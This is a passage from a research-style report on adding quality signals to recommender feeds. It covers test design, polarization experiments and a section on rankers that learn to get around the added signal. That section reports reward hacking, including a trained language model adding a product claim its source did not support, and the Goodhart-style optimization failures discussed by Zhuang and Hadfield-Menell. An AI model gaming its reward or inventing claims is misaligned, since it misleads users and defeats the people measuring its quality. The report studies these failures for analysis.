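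Some details are puzzling. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's recommendations rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, while the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6%. The effect also looks very large for such a small change. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the entire difference, people who saw one because of the bonus spent 93% more time on the app late at night that week.

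Even if the exact mechanism is uncertain, the case shows the risk of judging a small bonus by the few items it promotes. Inverse propensity scoring could not have predicted the lasting effects, because it assumes users and the rest of the feed behave as they did in the log.

### The cost of keeping the groups apart

Giving each group its own model, trained only on that group's data, avoids shared training. In Si's simulation, this reduced the average error for short videos from 1.8 points to 0.3 but made individual tests unreliable. When both groups had identical formulas, the difference in their share of short videos was still significant in 94% of runs, instead of the intended 5%. The two models had come to differ by chance, which the usual standard error doesn't account for. With a fifth of users in the treatment group, the average error for the original comparison grew to 1.9 points.

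Si proposes training both models on all the data but with different weights. For each record, another model estimates the chance that a similar record came from the treatment group. That chance, divided by the treatment group's share of users, is the weight on the record's loss when training the treatment model. If half the users are in the treatment group and 60% of similar records come from it, the record gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 in the treatment model and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 in the control model. These weights are ratios of probabilities, as in inverse propensity scoring, but they correct the training data instead of the final average.

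This method reduced the average error to 0.2 points. But in 45% of runs with identical formulas, it still showed false differences in the share of short videos, so it needs better standard errors before a company can rely on it for that measure.

A stricter design divides the content as well as the users, so that the treatment group sees only posts from creators in the treatment group. This design reduced bias the most in Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, but it leaves each person with fewer posts to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that restriction at Snap by running the design with identical feeds in every group. Cutting the share of available creators from 70% to 10% lowered viewing time for exploration content (new posts from creators the viewer has no connection with) by 12.3% and completed stories by 19.0%. The effects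 on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

Shen and colleagues explain the loss by comparing the best match a viewer can find in the full pool of n posts with the best match in a random fraction p of it. If very good matches become rare at an exponential rate, the proportion lost is roughly

L = ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577)

With a tenth of the posts, the loss is about 31% for a pool of 1,000 and 16% for a pool of a million, so a larger platform suffers less. If exceptional matches are more common, in what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, the loss is approximately

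L = 1 − p^(1/α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Pool size no longer matters. At α = 10, keeping a tenth of the posts costs about 21% on any platform. The results at Snap were consistent with the heavy-tailed version.

This problem especially affects curated content because the pool is small. If a platform used the 39 news outlets from Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment and gave each group a tenth of them, each group would have about four. A drop in news reading could then be due to the shortage of outlets instead of the ranking rule. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating this loss before a test and choosing another design if it is too large.

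Platforms can also assign whole countries to one feed or the other, but people in different countries watch some of the same content, and there are few countries to compare. Platforms can instead switch everyone back and forth between the two feeds, which avoids having two groups at the same time. But what people saw in one period can affect what they do in the next, so switching is a poor way to test a quality term whose effect on retention might take months to appear.

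### People a small test leaves out

Most tests assign viewers to groups, and a creator whose audience is mostly outside the treatment group has little reason to react. Suppose a quality term gives a careful publisher 20% more views from users who have the new feed. If those users account for 1% of its audience, its total views rise by 0.2%, too little to notice. A full launch would raise its total views by 20%, perhaps enough to hire another reporter. Publishers with low scores would also have much more reason to change their work, or to learn how to raise their scores. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say ranking affects them in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

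Testing the change on a few creators causes a different problem. If only 1% of eligible posts get a quality boost, they can overtake the other 99%. After a full launch, all eligible posts would get the boost and compete with one another, so each would gain less. Li, Wang and Wang describe a correction from earlier work, in which the platform places each test post where it would have ranked if every eligible post had received the boost.

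Dividing both creators and viewers lets a test creator's whole available audience use the same feed, but that audience is smaller than usual. In Shen and colleagues' model, the engagement that creators receive falls on average by the same percentage as viewers' engagement, and creators might react to that loss as well as to the quality term.

Averages can hide effects on particular viewers too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1% average change could be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Several platforms at their workshop often found that the effects of a change differed widely by country, age or frequency of use, though other participants thought most ranking changes affected everyone in fairly similar proportion. A company that expects a quality term to matter most for a vulnerable minority needs a test large enough to measure the effect on that group separately.

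### When a longer test changed the answer

A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have made the quality terms at Facebook and YouTube look like mistakes. Both seemed to reduce activity slightly at first, but after three months YouTube's had raised watch time, and after two years Facebook's had raised activity.

One possible explanation is that low-quality posts increase activity immediately but slowly drive people away. Suppose that removing the quality terms makes the remaining users 0.4% more active, about the gain Facebook saw after a month, but causes an extra 0.05% of the original users to leave each month. Both the explanation's details and the rate of leaving are invented. Total activity would be up by about 0.35% after one month, but the gain would be gone after eight months, and activity would be down by about 0.8% after two years.

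A two-week test would have to detect a loss of about 0.025% of users to reveal this in time. For comparison, Meta's 14-day test of its survey question about returning had a margin of error of 0.026% for sessions per user. A company could therefore run a very large test, find a clear gain in engagement and no clear change in retention, and still make the wrong decision.

Quality terms don't always do better over time, and an early result can overstate the lasting effect or have the opposite sign. In the sleep-reminder experiment, a week after the campaign, the rise in total use had shrunk by more than half, and it later vanished. The published accounts of the Facebook and YouTube cases leave out important details. They don't give the size of Facebook's two-year decline or the month when the early gain turned into a loss. Facebook also removed several terms at once, so we can't tell from the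 two-year result what each one contributed.

A long holdout also means knowingly keeping some people on what may be a worse feed. And it doesn't measure how creators would respond if the change applied to everyone. Facebook's holdout users saw posts by people who were writing for everyone else's feed, where the quality terms still applied. If Facebook had removed those terms for everybody, clickbait publishers would have had more reason to expand, and the decline might have been larger or come sooner.

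## Whether small mixtures change users' attitudes and behavior

When companies test a new feed, they mostly measure what people do on the platform, such as how long they stay and whether they return. A feed can also affect what people see, how they rate the experience and what they think, and these outcomes don't always improve together. For example, a feed might show people far less hostile content without changing their opinion of the other political party, or it might improve that opinion but make the platform less pleasant to use.

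Researchers have studied affective polarization more than any other attitude. This is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own side 70 and the other side 30 has a gap of 40 points.

### How much of the feed changed

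The largest experiment on adding such signals began as a competition. Researchers submitted ideas for better ranking, and the organizers, advised by a panel of judges, chose three and added two of their own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit to one of the five rankers or to a control group that kept each platform's normal ranking. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election.

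The platforms took no part in the experiment. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds and sent the posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The control group's feeds also went through the server but came back unchanged, so both groups had the same delay.

| Ranker | What it did | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
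| Uprank Bridging | Sorted posts and comments by six traits, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Moved posts by about 30% of the list's length |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Sorted by the same traits minus others such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage | Moved posts by about 30% of the list's length |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | All political posts, with more added if they made up less than 15% of the feed |
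| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal voicing doubts about immigration | The most political 20% of posts |
| Add News | Inserted news posts, matched to each person's interests, from 95 reliable outlets | Up to 15% of a day's posts |

The two bridging rankers made large changes to the feed. They sorted by the classifiers' scores with no engagement term, so the platform's ranking mattered mainly for selecting the 50 or so posts to be sorted. A random shuffle moves each post by about a third of the list on average, so a 30% shift means little of the platform's original order remained.

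Add News is closest to a small mixture because it deleted nothing and reserved a limited share of the feed for curated items. It used the same mix of left-leaning, moderate and right-leaning outlets that Yu and colleagues used on YouTube.

The five rankers changed only a small part of people's social media use because the extension worked only in Chrome on a computer. Participants spent an average of roughly ten minutes a day there on the three platforms combined. About half of them said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, including on phones and other apps.

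A shorter experiment on X changed fewer kinds of content but covered a larger share of participants' use of the platform. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days in summer 2024. A language model checked every political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four.

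The 2024 preprint of that study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports how much participants' exposure to hostile posts changed. These posts made up 10.6% of what people saw during the first three days, when the feed was normal. For the next seven days, one experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. A second experiment inserted extra hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so they saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day in the first experiment and four more in the second. The researchers told participants to use X only in the browser, so the changes covered nearly all their X use if they complied.

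Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that supplied whole feeds. Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky and compared three feeds over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one showed the newest first, and one used a "diversified extremity" algorithm. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers wrote all three and knew exactly how each worked.

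The engagement feed showed people more contentious content, including more moral outrage and more political posts, than the chronological and diversified feeds did. Diversification wasn't necessary to reduce this content, since replacing the engagement ranking with chronological order also reduced it.

### Effects on political attitudes

Across the five rankers, Stray and colleagues found that affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. On the thermometers, the gap between the two sides shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40.

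The thermometer result is less certain than the result for the full index. Its standard error is 0.79 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point drop to a very slight rise. The full index, which also includes questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party, is significant at the 5% level. The gap seems to have narrowed from both ends, since people felt slightly warmer toward the other side (by 0.025 standard deviations) and slightly cooler toward their own (by 0.028), though neither change was significant by itself. The pooled result is therefore only weak evidence that a new ranking will make people like their opponents more.

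The results for each ranker are below. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, time is in minutes per day, and † marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
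| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

Polarization fell under all five rankers, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The differences between the rankers could easily be due to chance, so the experiment can't show which one is best. For instance, the two bridging rankers' results are too close to establish that promoting constructive posts works only if the feed also demotes toxic ones.

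Testing eight survey outcomes is another reason for caution. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, at least one result would still appear "significant" about a third of the time. A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by eight, and the pooled drop in polarization, with a p-value of about 2%, would no longer be significant. That correction may be too harsh, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization and the researchers had registered the pooled test in advance.

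The rankers had no significant effect on most other attitudes, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and beliefs about how much the other side supports it. But trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

News knowledge didn't improve either, even under Add News, the one ranker designed to raise it. In each survey, people saw five recent headlines, some of them altered, and judged which were true. The Add News group did slightly worse than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Five headlines are a crude test, and the inserted posts may not have covered those stories. Still, the result is a reason not to treat exposure to news as proof that people have learned something.

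The published results do not show whether the effects grew or faded. After the first survey, participants answered a second in the week before the election and a third in January, and the analysis combines these two into a single average effect. The supplement reports how much each ranker changed the feeds from day to day but gives no separate attitude results for the two later surveys. The average probably reflects the pre-election survey more, because 5,700 people answered it and 3,739 answered the January one.

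Three of the rankers did not start changing X and Reddit until early October, or Facebook until October 21, so the election survey measured their effects after less than a month on X and Reddit and a week or two on Facebook. The bridging rankers had started on September 6, but even for them, the last attitude survey came about four and a half months into the experiment, before it ended.

Piccardi and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect after one week. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than the control group did, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The effects didn't differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Both confidence intervals are wide, however, and the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

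The similar size of the two effects is surprising, since one group saw roughly 15 fewer hostile posts a day and the other only about four more. If attitudes responded in proportion to the number of posts, the first effect should have been several times larger. Perhaps the added posts were worse than the ones people normally saw, or a few hostile posts cause most of the harm. With intervals this wide, the similarity could also be due to chance.

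Changing the number of hostile posts affected the emotions people reported during use more than those they reported afterward. In short surveys that sometimes appeared in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and almost 4 points less sadness on 100-point scales, and those who saw more reported increases of about the same size. When the researchers asked afterward about the whole week, they found no significant difference in emotions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge also put questions in people's feeds but got relatively few answers and found no significant effects.

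Evidence from Twitter also suggests that immediate reactions are easier to change than lasting attitudes. In a 2023 study, Milli and colleagues asked people how individual tweets made them feel. Tweets chosen by the engagement algorithm made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side than tweets from the chronological feed did. This is about six times the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but the two figures measure different things, and brief annoyance at a tweet may not change what someone tells a pollster about the other party months later.

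Brady and colleagues studied a different attitude, people's sense of what others consider normal. Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed made this sense less accurate. Someone who sees a lot of outrage may overestimate how common it is without becoming more extreme themselves.

### Effects on time and engagement

According to Stray and colleagues, the rankers reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%), but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes (about 11%). The changes in minutes are small because people spent so little time on these sites in the browser, but the percentage changes are large compared with those in the company tests described earlier.

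The pooled figures for time are almost identical to the results for the two bridging rankers alone, so they probably don't represent all five rankers equally. The likely reason is the statistical model, which compares people who enrolled together, on the same date and the same number of days after the change to their feeds. It starts the control group's count when the bridging rankers began, so people whose rankers started in October have few control users to compare with. A simple average of the five rankers' separate results gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of only 0.13 on X.

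The gain on X also didn't occur under every ranker. Diverse Approval, which promoted political posts that both sides would supposedly find engaging, reduced time on X by about 17%. The pooled gain disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had used X for more than five minutes a week before the experiment, so it must have come from those heavier users.

Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, although the study's subtitle promises less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Stafford speculates that X had become so infuriating that the new rankings felt like a respite, which would explain why heavy users stayed longer. The researchers say they don't know why X differed. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level. The extension couldn't measure phone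 use, so some people may have switched devices.

Reports on the X experiment also disagree about engagement. The 2024 preprint by Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, sessions, or the rates of likes and reposts. Two articles about the published version report some declines. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at a slightly higher rate with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

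These findings are compatible if hostile posts keep people scrolling without making them more likely to react to any one post. The change would then look like an improvement to a platform that measured likes per post, but a loss to one that measured total time spent.

### How people rated the changed feeds

People in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. This result is statistically stronger than the drop in polarization and would remain significant under the strict correction for eight outcomes. The surveys asked whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world.

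Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that people find it unpleasant to read bad news and posts that contradict their beliefs. They also suggest that the rankers may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they didn't follow. That could explain the result for Challenging Stereotypes but not for Add News, which removed nothing. In a blog post on the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray adds that the team never really had a chance to test the rankers with users and improve them first.

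A feed can be less polarizing without being less pleasant. The ranker that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization with no significant decline in reported experience. Northwestern University reported that people had a positive experience with both the diversified and chronological feeds on Bluesky. In the X experiment, 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

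A platform that relied on the four questions alone could also draw the wrong conclusions, because the questions don't distinguish useful discomfort from ordinary discomfort. A person who sees more reporting about a war may truthfully say that something they saw affected them negatively, and still be glad to have seen it.

### Larger changes that left polarization alone

The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram suggest that a complete change of algorithm does not reduce polarization much more than a modest change in content. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* calls this partnership between Meta and 17 independent academics the most ambitious social science of social media to date. Its experiments gave people chronological feeds, showed them fewer reshared posts, demoted sources that shared their politics, or removed political advertisements. None of these changes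 had a detectable effect on affective polarization or the other political attitudes the researchers measured.

The chronological feeds changed what people saw and cut the time they spent on the platforms, but their political attitudes stayed about the same.

One explanation is that the Meta experiments changed the wrong features of the feed. *Platform-independent experiments on social media* (Allen and Tucker, 2025) discusses the X experiment as a way to study feeds without a platform's cooperation. According to Giglietto's summary, which has the same title, Allen and Tucker note that the X experiment targeted the content of individual posts, whereas Meta's experiments changed broader features such as the order of the feed or the sources in it. A chronological feed may remove some hostile posts and add others, and the effects could cancel out. Even a post from one's own party can be a calm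 argument or an attack.

Earlier research fits this explanation. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues cites two field experiments that showed people more content from the other side. One reduced polarization and the other increased it. A difference in the tone or quality of the posts could explain the opposite results, and counting how many posts came from the other side would not detect it.

Differences between the platforms may also explain the different results. X had loosened its moderation by 2024, so it probably had more hostile content to remove than Facebook did in 2020. If X were the main reason for the effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, excluding its heavier users should have reduced the effect, but the evidence is conflicting. Among people who hadn't used X at all before the experiment, polarization fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. Among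 everyone who had used X for no more than five minutes a week, it fell by 0.027, the same as in the full sample.

The null results and the small positive ones may not conflict, since a null result doesn't rule out an effect too small for the experiment to detect. The interval for the pooled effect in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge runs from about 0.003 to 0.051 standard deviations, and a true effect near the bottom of that range would be almost impossible to detect in any survey.

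Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's own algorithm shifted toward more conservative opinions, but Stray and colleagues note that their affective polarization did not change. Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) reports that the algorithmic feed had more political posts, a larger share of posts from activists, and fewer posts from traditional news organizations. People who switched to it were also more likely to maintain or increase their use of X.

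An experiment that measured only affective polarization would have missed the political effect of X's algorithm, because people can change their minds about an issue without changing how much they dislike the other party. This limits what the Prosocial Ranking Challenge can rule out, since its main survey outcomes didn't include opinions on policy.

### Whether the effects are large enough to matter

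A drop of 1.5 points in a 40-point gap leaves more than 96% of the gap in place. In their commentary on the X experiment, Allen and Tucker ask what a two-point change on a 100-point thermometer means. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that scholars disagree about whether affective polarization leads to political violence or weaker support for democracy. Their rankers slightly reduced polarization but did not detectably change support for partisan violence, so even a much larger drop in polarization might not produce the benefits people care about most.

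One reply is that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year over four decades, so a drop of 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of that rise. Piccardi and colleagues similarly compare their effects with about three years of change. These comparisons give context, but they make the effects sound larger than they are because the yearly rise is small. They also don't show that a platform could reverse another two and a half years of the rise by running the ranker for longer.

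Small average changes can still matter across a large population. Suppose polarization follows a bell curve among 100 million users and a new feed lowers everyone's by 0.027 standard deviations. About 9.5% of users, instead of 10%, would then be above the old cutoff for the most polarized tenth, a drop of nearly 500,000 people. Whether that is a lot depends on the drawbacks of the change and on what those people would otherwise have done.

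Advocates also argue that a platform can apply a new ranking to everyone every day, indefinitely, without having to recruit people again. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found that other attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-time interventions such as a conversation or a quiz, lowered it by an average of 5.4 points. That is more than three times the effect of the new rankers, but the review raised doubts about how long such effects last.

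This is a good reason to accept a smaller effect, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". Without separate results for the election and January surveys, the experiment can't show whether the effect was compounding, steady or fading. The paper argues that six months was long enough for people to adjust, based on industry experience that users take about three months to respond to a change.

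The researchers also expect a larger effect if a platform applied their rankers on phones, where people do most of their social media reading. This is plausible, since the extension changed only a small part of people's daily use. But the effect might not grow in proportion to the time people spend on the reranked feed. Participants in the X experiment had the feed open for an average of 44 minutes a day, many times longer than participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent on X in the browser, and their attitudes moved by only about two points. That experiment lasted a week, so it can't show what the same exposure would do over several months.

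Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points on X and with 0.96 points in an earlier Facebook experiment in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side, and they suggest the results may replicate. The agreement is encouraging, but the 2.1 points on X measure only warmth toward the other party, while the 1.5 points measure the gap between feelings toward the two sides. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant change in feelings toward the other side alone.

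The experiments may also miss effects that would appear only if the whole platform changed. Participants' friends kept their normal feeds and, as in any small test, people writing posts had little reason to change what they wrote. If less polarized users share less polarizing material, a platform-wide change could also improve other people's feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such feedback and interaction limit what randomized trials can show by themselves, as they do in public health and climate science.

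The missing feedback could also weaken the effect of a platform-wide change. Friends might share calmer posts, but authors who lost attention could look for new ways to provoke people, and the recommender could adjust to users' new behavior.

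## Whether the trained system learns to get around the added signal

A recommender keeps learning after a platform changes its ranking score, so an effect that appears at launch may not last. Suppose a platform scores posts for civility by their wording and adds the score to its ranking. At first, people see fewer insults and find the feed less hostile. Over the next few months, the ranker retrains on new clicks and begins to favor posts that provoke people in polite language. The average civility score is still the same as at launch and engagement has returned to its earlier level, but readers find the feed as hostile as it was before the change.

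A system gets around the added signal when it later changes in a way that restores engagement while the signal's intended effect fades, even if the signal's measured value stays high. Training on clicks is enough to cause this, without any planning by the system, if polite provocation gets more clicks than polite conversation.

### Telling it apart from a weak or drifting signal

A quality weight that is too small fails from the first day because it hardly changes the order of posts. A fixed weight can also lose influence when engineers change another part of the ranker. In that case the measured signal also falls, and increasing the weight fixes the problem. In the civility example, increasing the weight might only promote more posts that are polite but provocative.

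| Failure | Measured signal | Independently judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Weight too small | Hardly rises at launch | Hardly rises at launch |
| Drift after an update | Falls when the ranker changes | Falls at the same time |
| Getting around the signal | Stays high | Rises at launch, then falls back |

To see the difference, the platform needs a judgment of quality that plays no part in the ranking, such as fresh ratings by people who don't know the civility score. *CHASE* (2026), a study of how ranking reshapes online content, summarizes a well-known laboratory version of this test by Gao and colleagues. They optimized a model against a reward model, which is a model that has learned to give scores. Continued optimization could eventually lower the first model's performance, as measured by a separate "gold" reward model.

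The platform can also compare users who have the signal with a holdout group that doesn't. If independent raters prefer the first group's feed by ten points at launch and by two points a year later, the effect has faded. The ranker may have learned to get around the signal, but the gap could also narrow because the two groups share training data or because people have changed what they post. A third group with a frozen copy of the launch-day ranker would help separate these causes. If the frozen ranker still picks better posts from today's pool than the retrained one, retraining is probably responsible.

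A recovery in engagement, like YouTube's after it demoted tabloid-style videos, is weak evidence by itself that the system learned to get around the added signal. The recommender may have learned other ways to hold people's attention, or people may have liked the better videos.

### What has to be true for it to happen

Few people would dispute the argument's starting point, that every quality score omits part of what it stands for. Meta's survey question on Reels measures interest but not accuracy, and a civility score measures wording but not contempt.

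For the system to learn to get around the signal, engagement must also reward the loss of whatever the signal omits. The workshop participants' reports suggest that it often does, but not always. If accurate posts engage people as well as inaccurate ones do, training for engagement does not favor inaccurate posts, even if nobody measures accuracy.

Finally, the system must be able to find items that engage people and score well on the signal but lack the quality the signal omits. The bell-curve model from the discussion of score blending shows how this ability depends on the strength of the search. Suppose civility is unrelated to both engagement and accuracy, and accuracy has a correlation of −0.3 with engagement. The feed ranks by engagement plus 0.2 times civility and ignores accuracy. The table gives the top post's expected scores, in standard deviations from the average candidate.

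| Candidates searched | Civility (measured) | Accuracy (omitted) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.64 | −0.95 | −0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.95 | −1.43 | −0.48 |

With the larger pool, the measured signal improves while overall quality gets worse. But the signal still helps at both pool sizes. Without it, the top post would have average civility and slightly lower accuracy (−0.97 with the smaller pool and −1.46 with the larger). The argument is therefore a reason to expect less from a signal than its measured value suggests, but it doesn't show that a platform would do better without one.

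Assuming that errors follow a bell curve effectively rules out extreme ones, and those can make the outcome much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) simulates a toy recommender in which past recommendations shift the user's preferences. Among 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the one with the highest measured score got 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the real goal. Another version scored 56,539 on both. The gap between measure and goal had a heavy tail, so a few versions had enormous errors, and choosing the version with the highest measured score meant choosing one of these. The paper says that this simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

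### A theorem about omitted attributes

The best-known formal result on this question is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). Its model describes the world as a set of attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lowest possible value. A machine increases an objective that includes only some of these attributes.

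The first theorem covers a machine that settles on a final state. In that state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and because attention and screen space are limited, their squares can't add up to more than 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

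| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization raises utility at first because revenue and engagement quality are scarce. Past the halfway state, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh the gains in the objective, and utility ends below its starting value. An operator who tested the objective only in the early stage would have seen a clear improvement.

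A second theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. The main condition is that, for any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a compact set, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, going far enough in any direction makes the state either impossible or bad. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute brings less benefit or uses up more resources. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Any fixed objective that leaves something out then eventually pushes utility below whatever level one chooses. (In my table's version of the arithmetic, the loss would stop at 14.1, because a negative value for diversity would use up the shared budget instead of freeing more of it.)

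Giving an attribute a small weight is different from omitting it. Suppose the objective also includes well-being, with a weight of 0.1. The best possible state has about 7.05 each for revenue and engagement quality, 0.7 for well-being and 0 for diversity. Well-being is far below its starting value, but it stays at 0.7 however long the optimization runs, and a larger weight would raise it. Diversity still falls to zero because the objective omits it. The theorem therefore applies to the parts of quality that the signal leaves out, and doesn't predict that a lightly weighted quality signal will stop working.

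Real feeds may not meet the theorem's assumptions. A post can be both accurate and engaging, so the two goals don't always compete. Platforms also keep changing the objectives their feeds optimize.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this last point to propose a remedy: the operator regularly rewrites the objective to include the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, these are initially revenue and engagement quality. Once all four attributes reach 5, they are equally worth raising, and the operator should stop. Each step improves utility if the steps are small and the machine doesn't waste resources. For a platform, this would mean regularly checking what its signal misses and changing what the signal measures, as well as adjusting the signal's weight.

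### Choosing posts and writing them

A feed ranker can only choose among existing posts, so to trade accuracy for engagement while keeping civility high, it needs a post that is already civil, engaging and wrong. A language model writes its own text, so it can produce that combination by changing a few words. In one sales pitch from an experiment described below, a trained model added that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

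The way a company trains a ranker also limits how freely it can learn to get around the added signal. *GenRec* (2026), a paper on a ranker at Netflix, describes a training method that gives more weight to engagements that tend to precede long-term satisfaction, such as those that bring members back. The model still learns from what people did, so it has less freedom to find workarounds than a model that tries out its own outputs and learns from their scores. Netflix chose the method for its simplicity, stability and cost.

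The ranker may not be the strongest optimizer in the company. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and test changes to an industrial recommender. It warns that a change can improve an internal score while hurting long-term user experience, so the system relies on live tests and can reject changes based on guardrail metrics. If those metrics include the quality signal but don't measure anything the signal misses, this process could select changes that get around the signal, even if no single ranker would have found them. Separately, the people who write posts can supply combinations that a ranker can't create.

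### The nearest evidence from recommenders

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a recommender gets around an added values-based signal. The long-term comparisons at Facebook and YouTube ran long enough to be useful, but their published results measure activity, not independently judged quality. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022) gives one reason for the gap: testing such questions on live systems is costly, risky and arguably unethical, so researchers use toy environments.

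In the closest study, *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to recommend products. The reward was the score from a conventional recommender, which scores every product for every user and was frozen during training. They counted how many different Amazon beauty products appeared in first place across 15,750 test users.

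| What ranked the products | Different products in first place |
|---|---|
| The scorer alone | 3,407 |
| The language model before reward training | 1,317 |
| After training on the full scores | 837 |
| After training on each product's average score only | 32 |
| After training on each user's difference from that average | 1,830 |

The scorer's rankings were varied, but a model trained on its scores concentrated its recommendations on fewer products. Part of each score reflects how well the product does with users in general, and training on that part alone produced nearly the same recommendations for everyone. Subtracting the average removed much of this concentration.

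The change was not visible in overall accuracy. The share of users whose next product appeared in the top ten went from 8.51% to 8.43%, which was not a significant difference. But among users whose next product was moderately popular, accuracy fell by 9% to 56% across the study's four main settings. The study was offline and used no values-based signal, so it isn't an example of a system getting around one. It shows that a score can work well for sorting items and badly as a training target, so testing it in one role doesn't establish that it is safe in the other.

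Other recommender studies find similar gaps between a reward and what it is meant to improve. In *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025), learned rewards and ranking accuracy diverged during training, while a simple rule that rewarded correct predictions tracked accuracy well. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), a model that improved some offline reward scores did not significantly change engagement in a live test. A version that learned from the reward only where it was reliable raised one main engagement metric by 0.43%.

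### Chatbots trained to please or persuade

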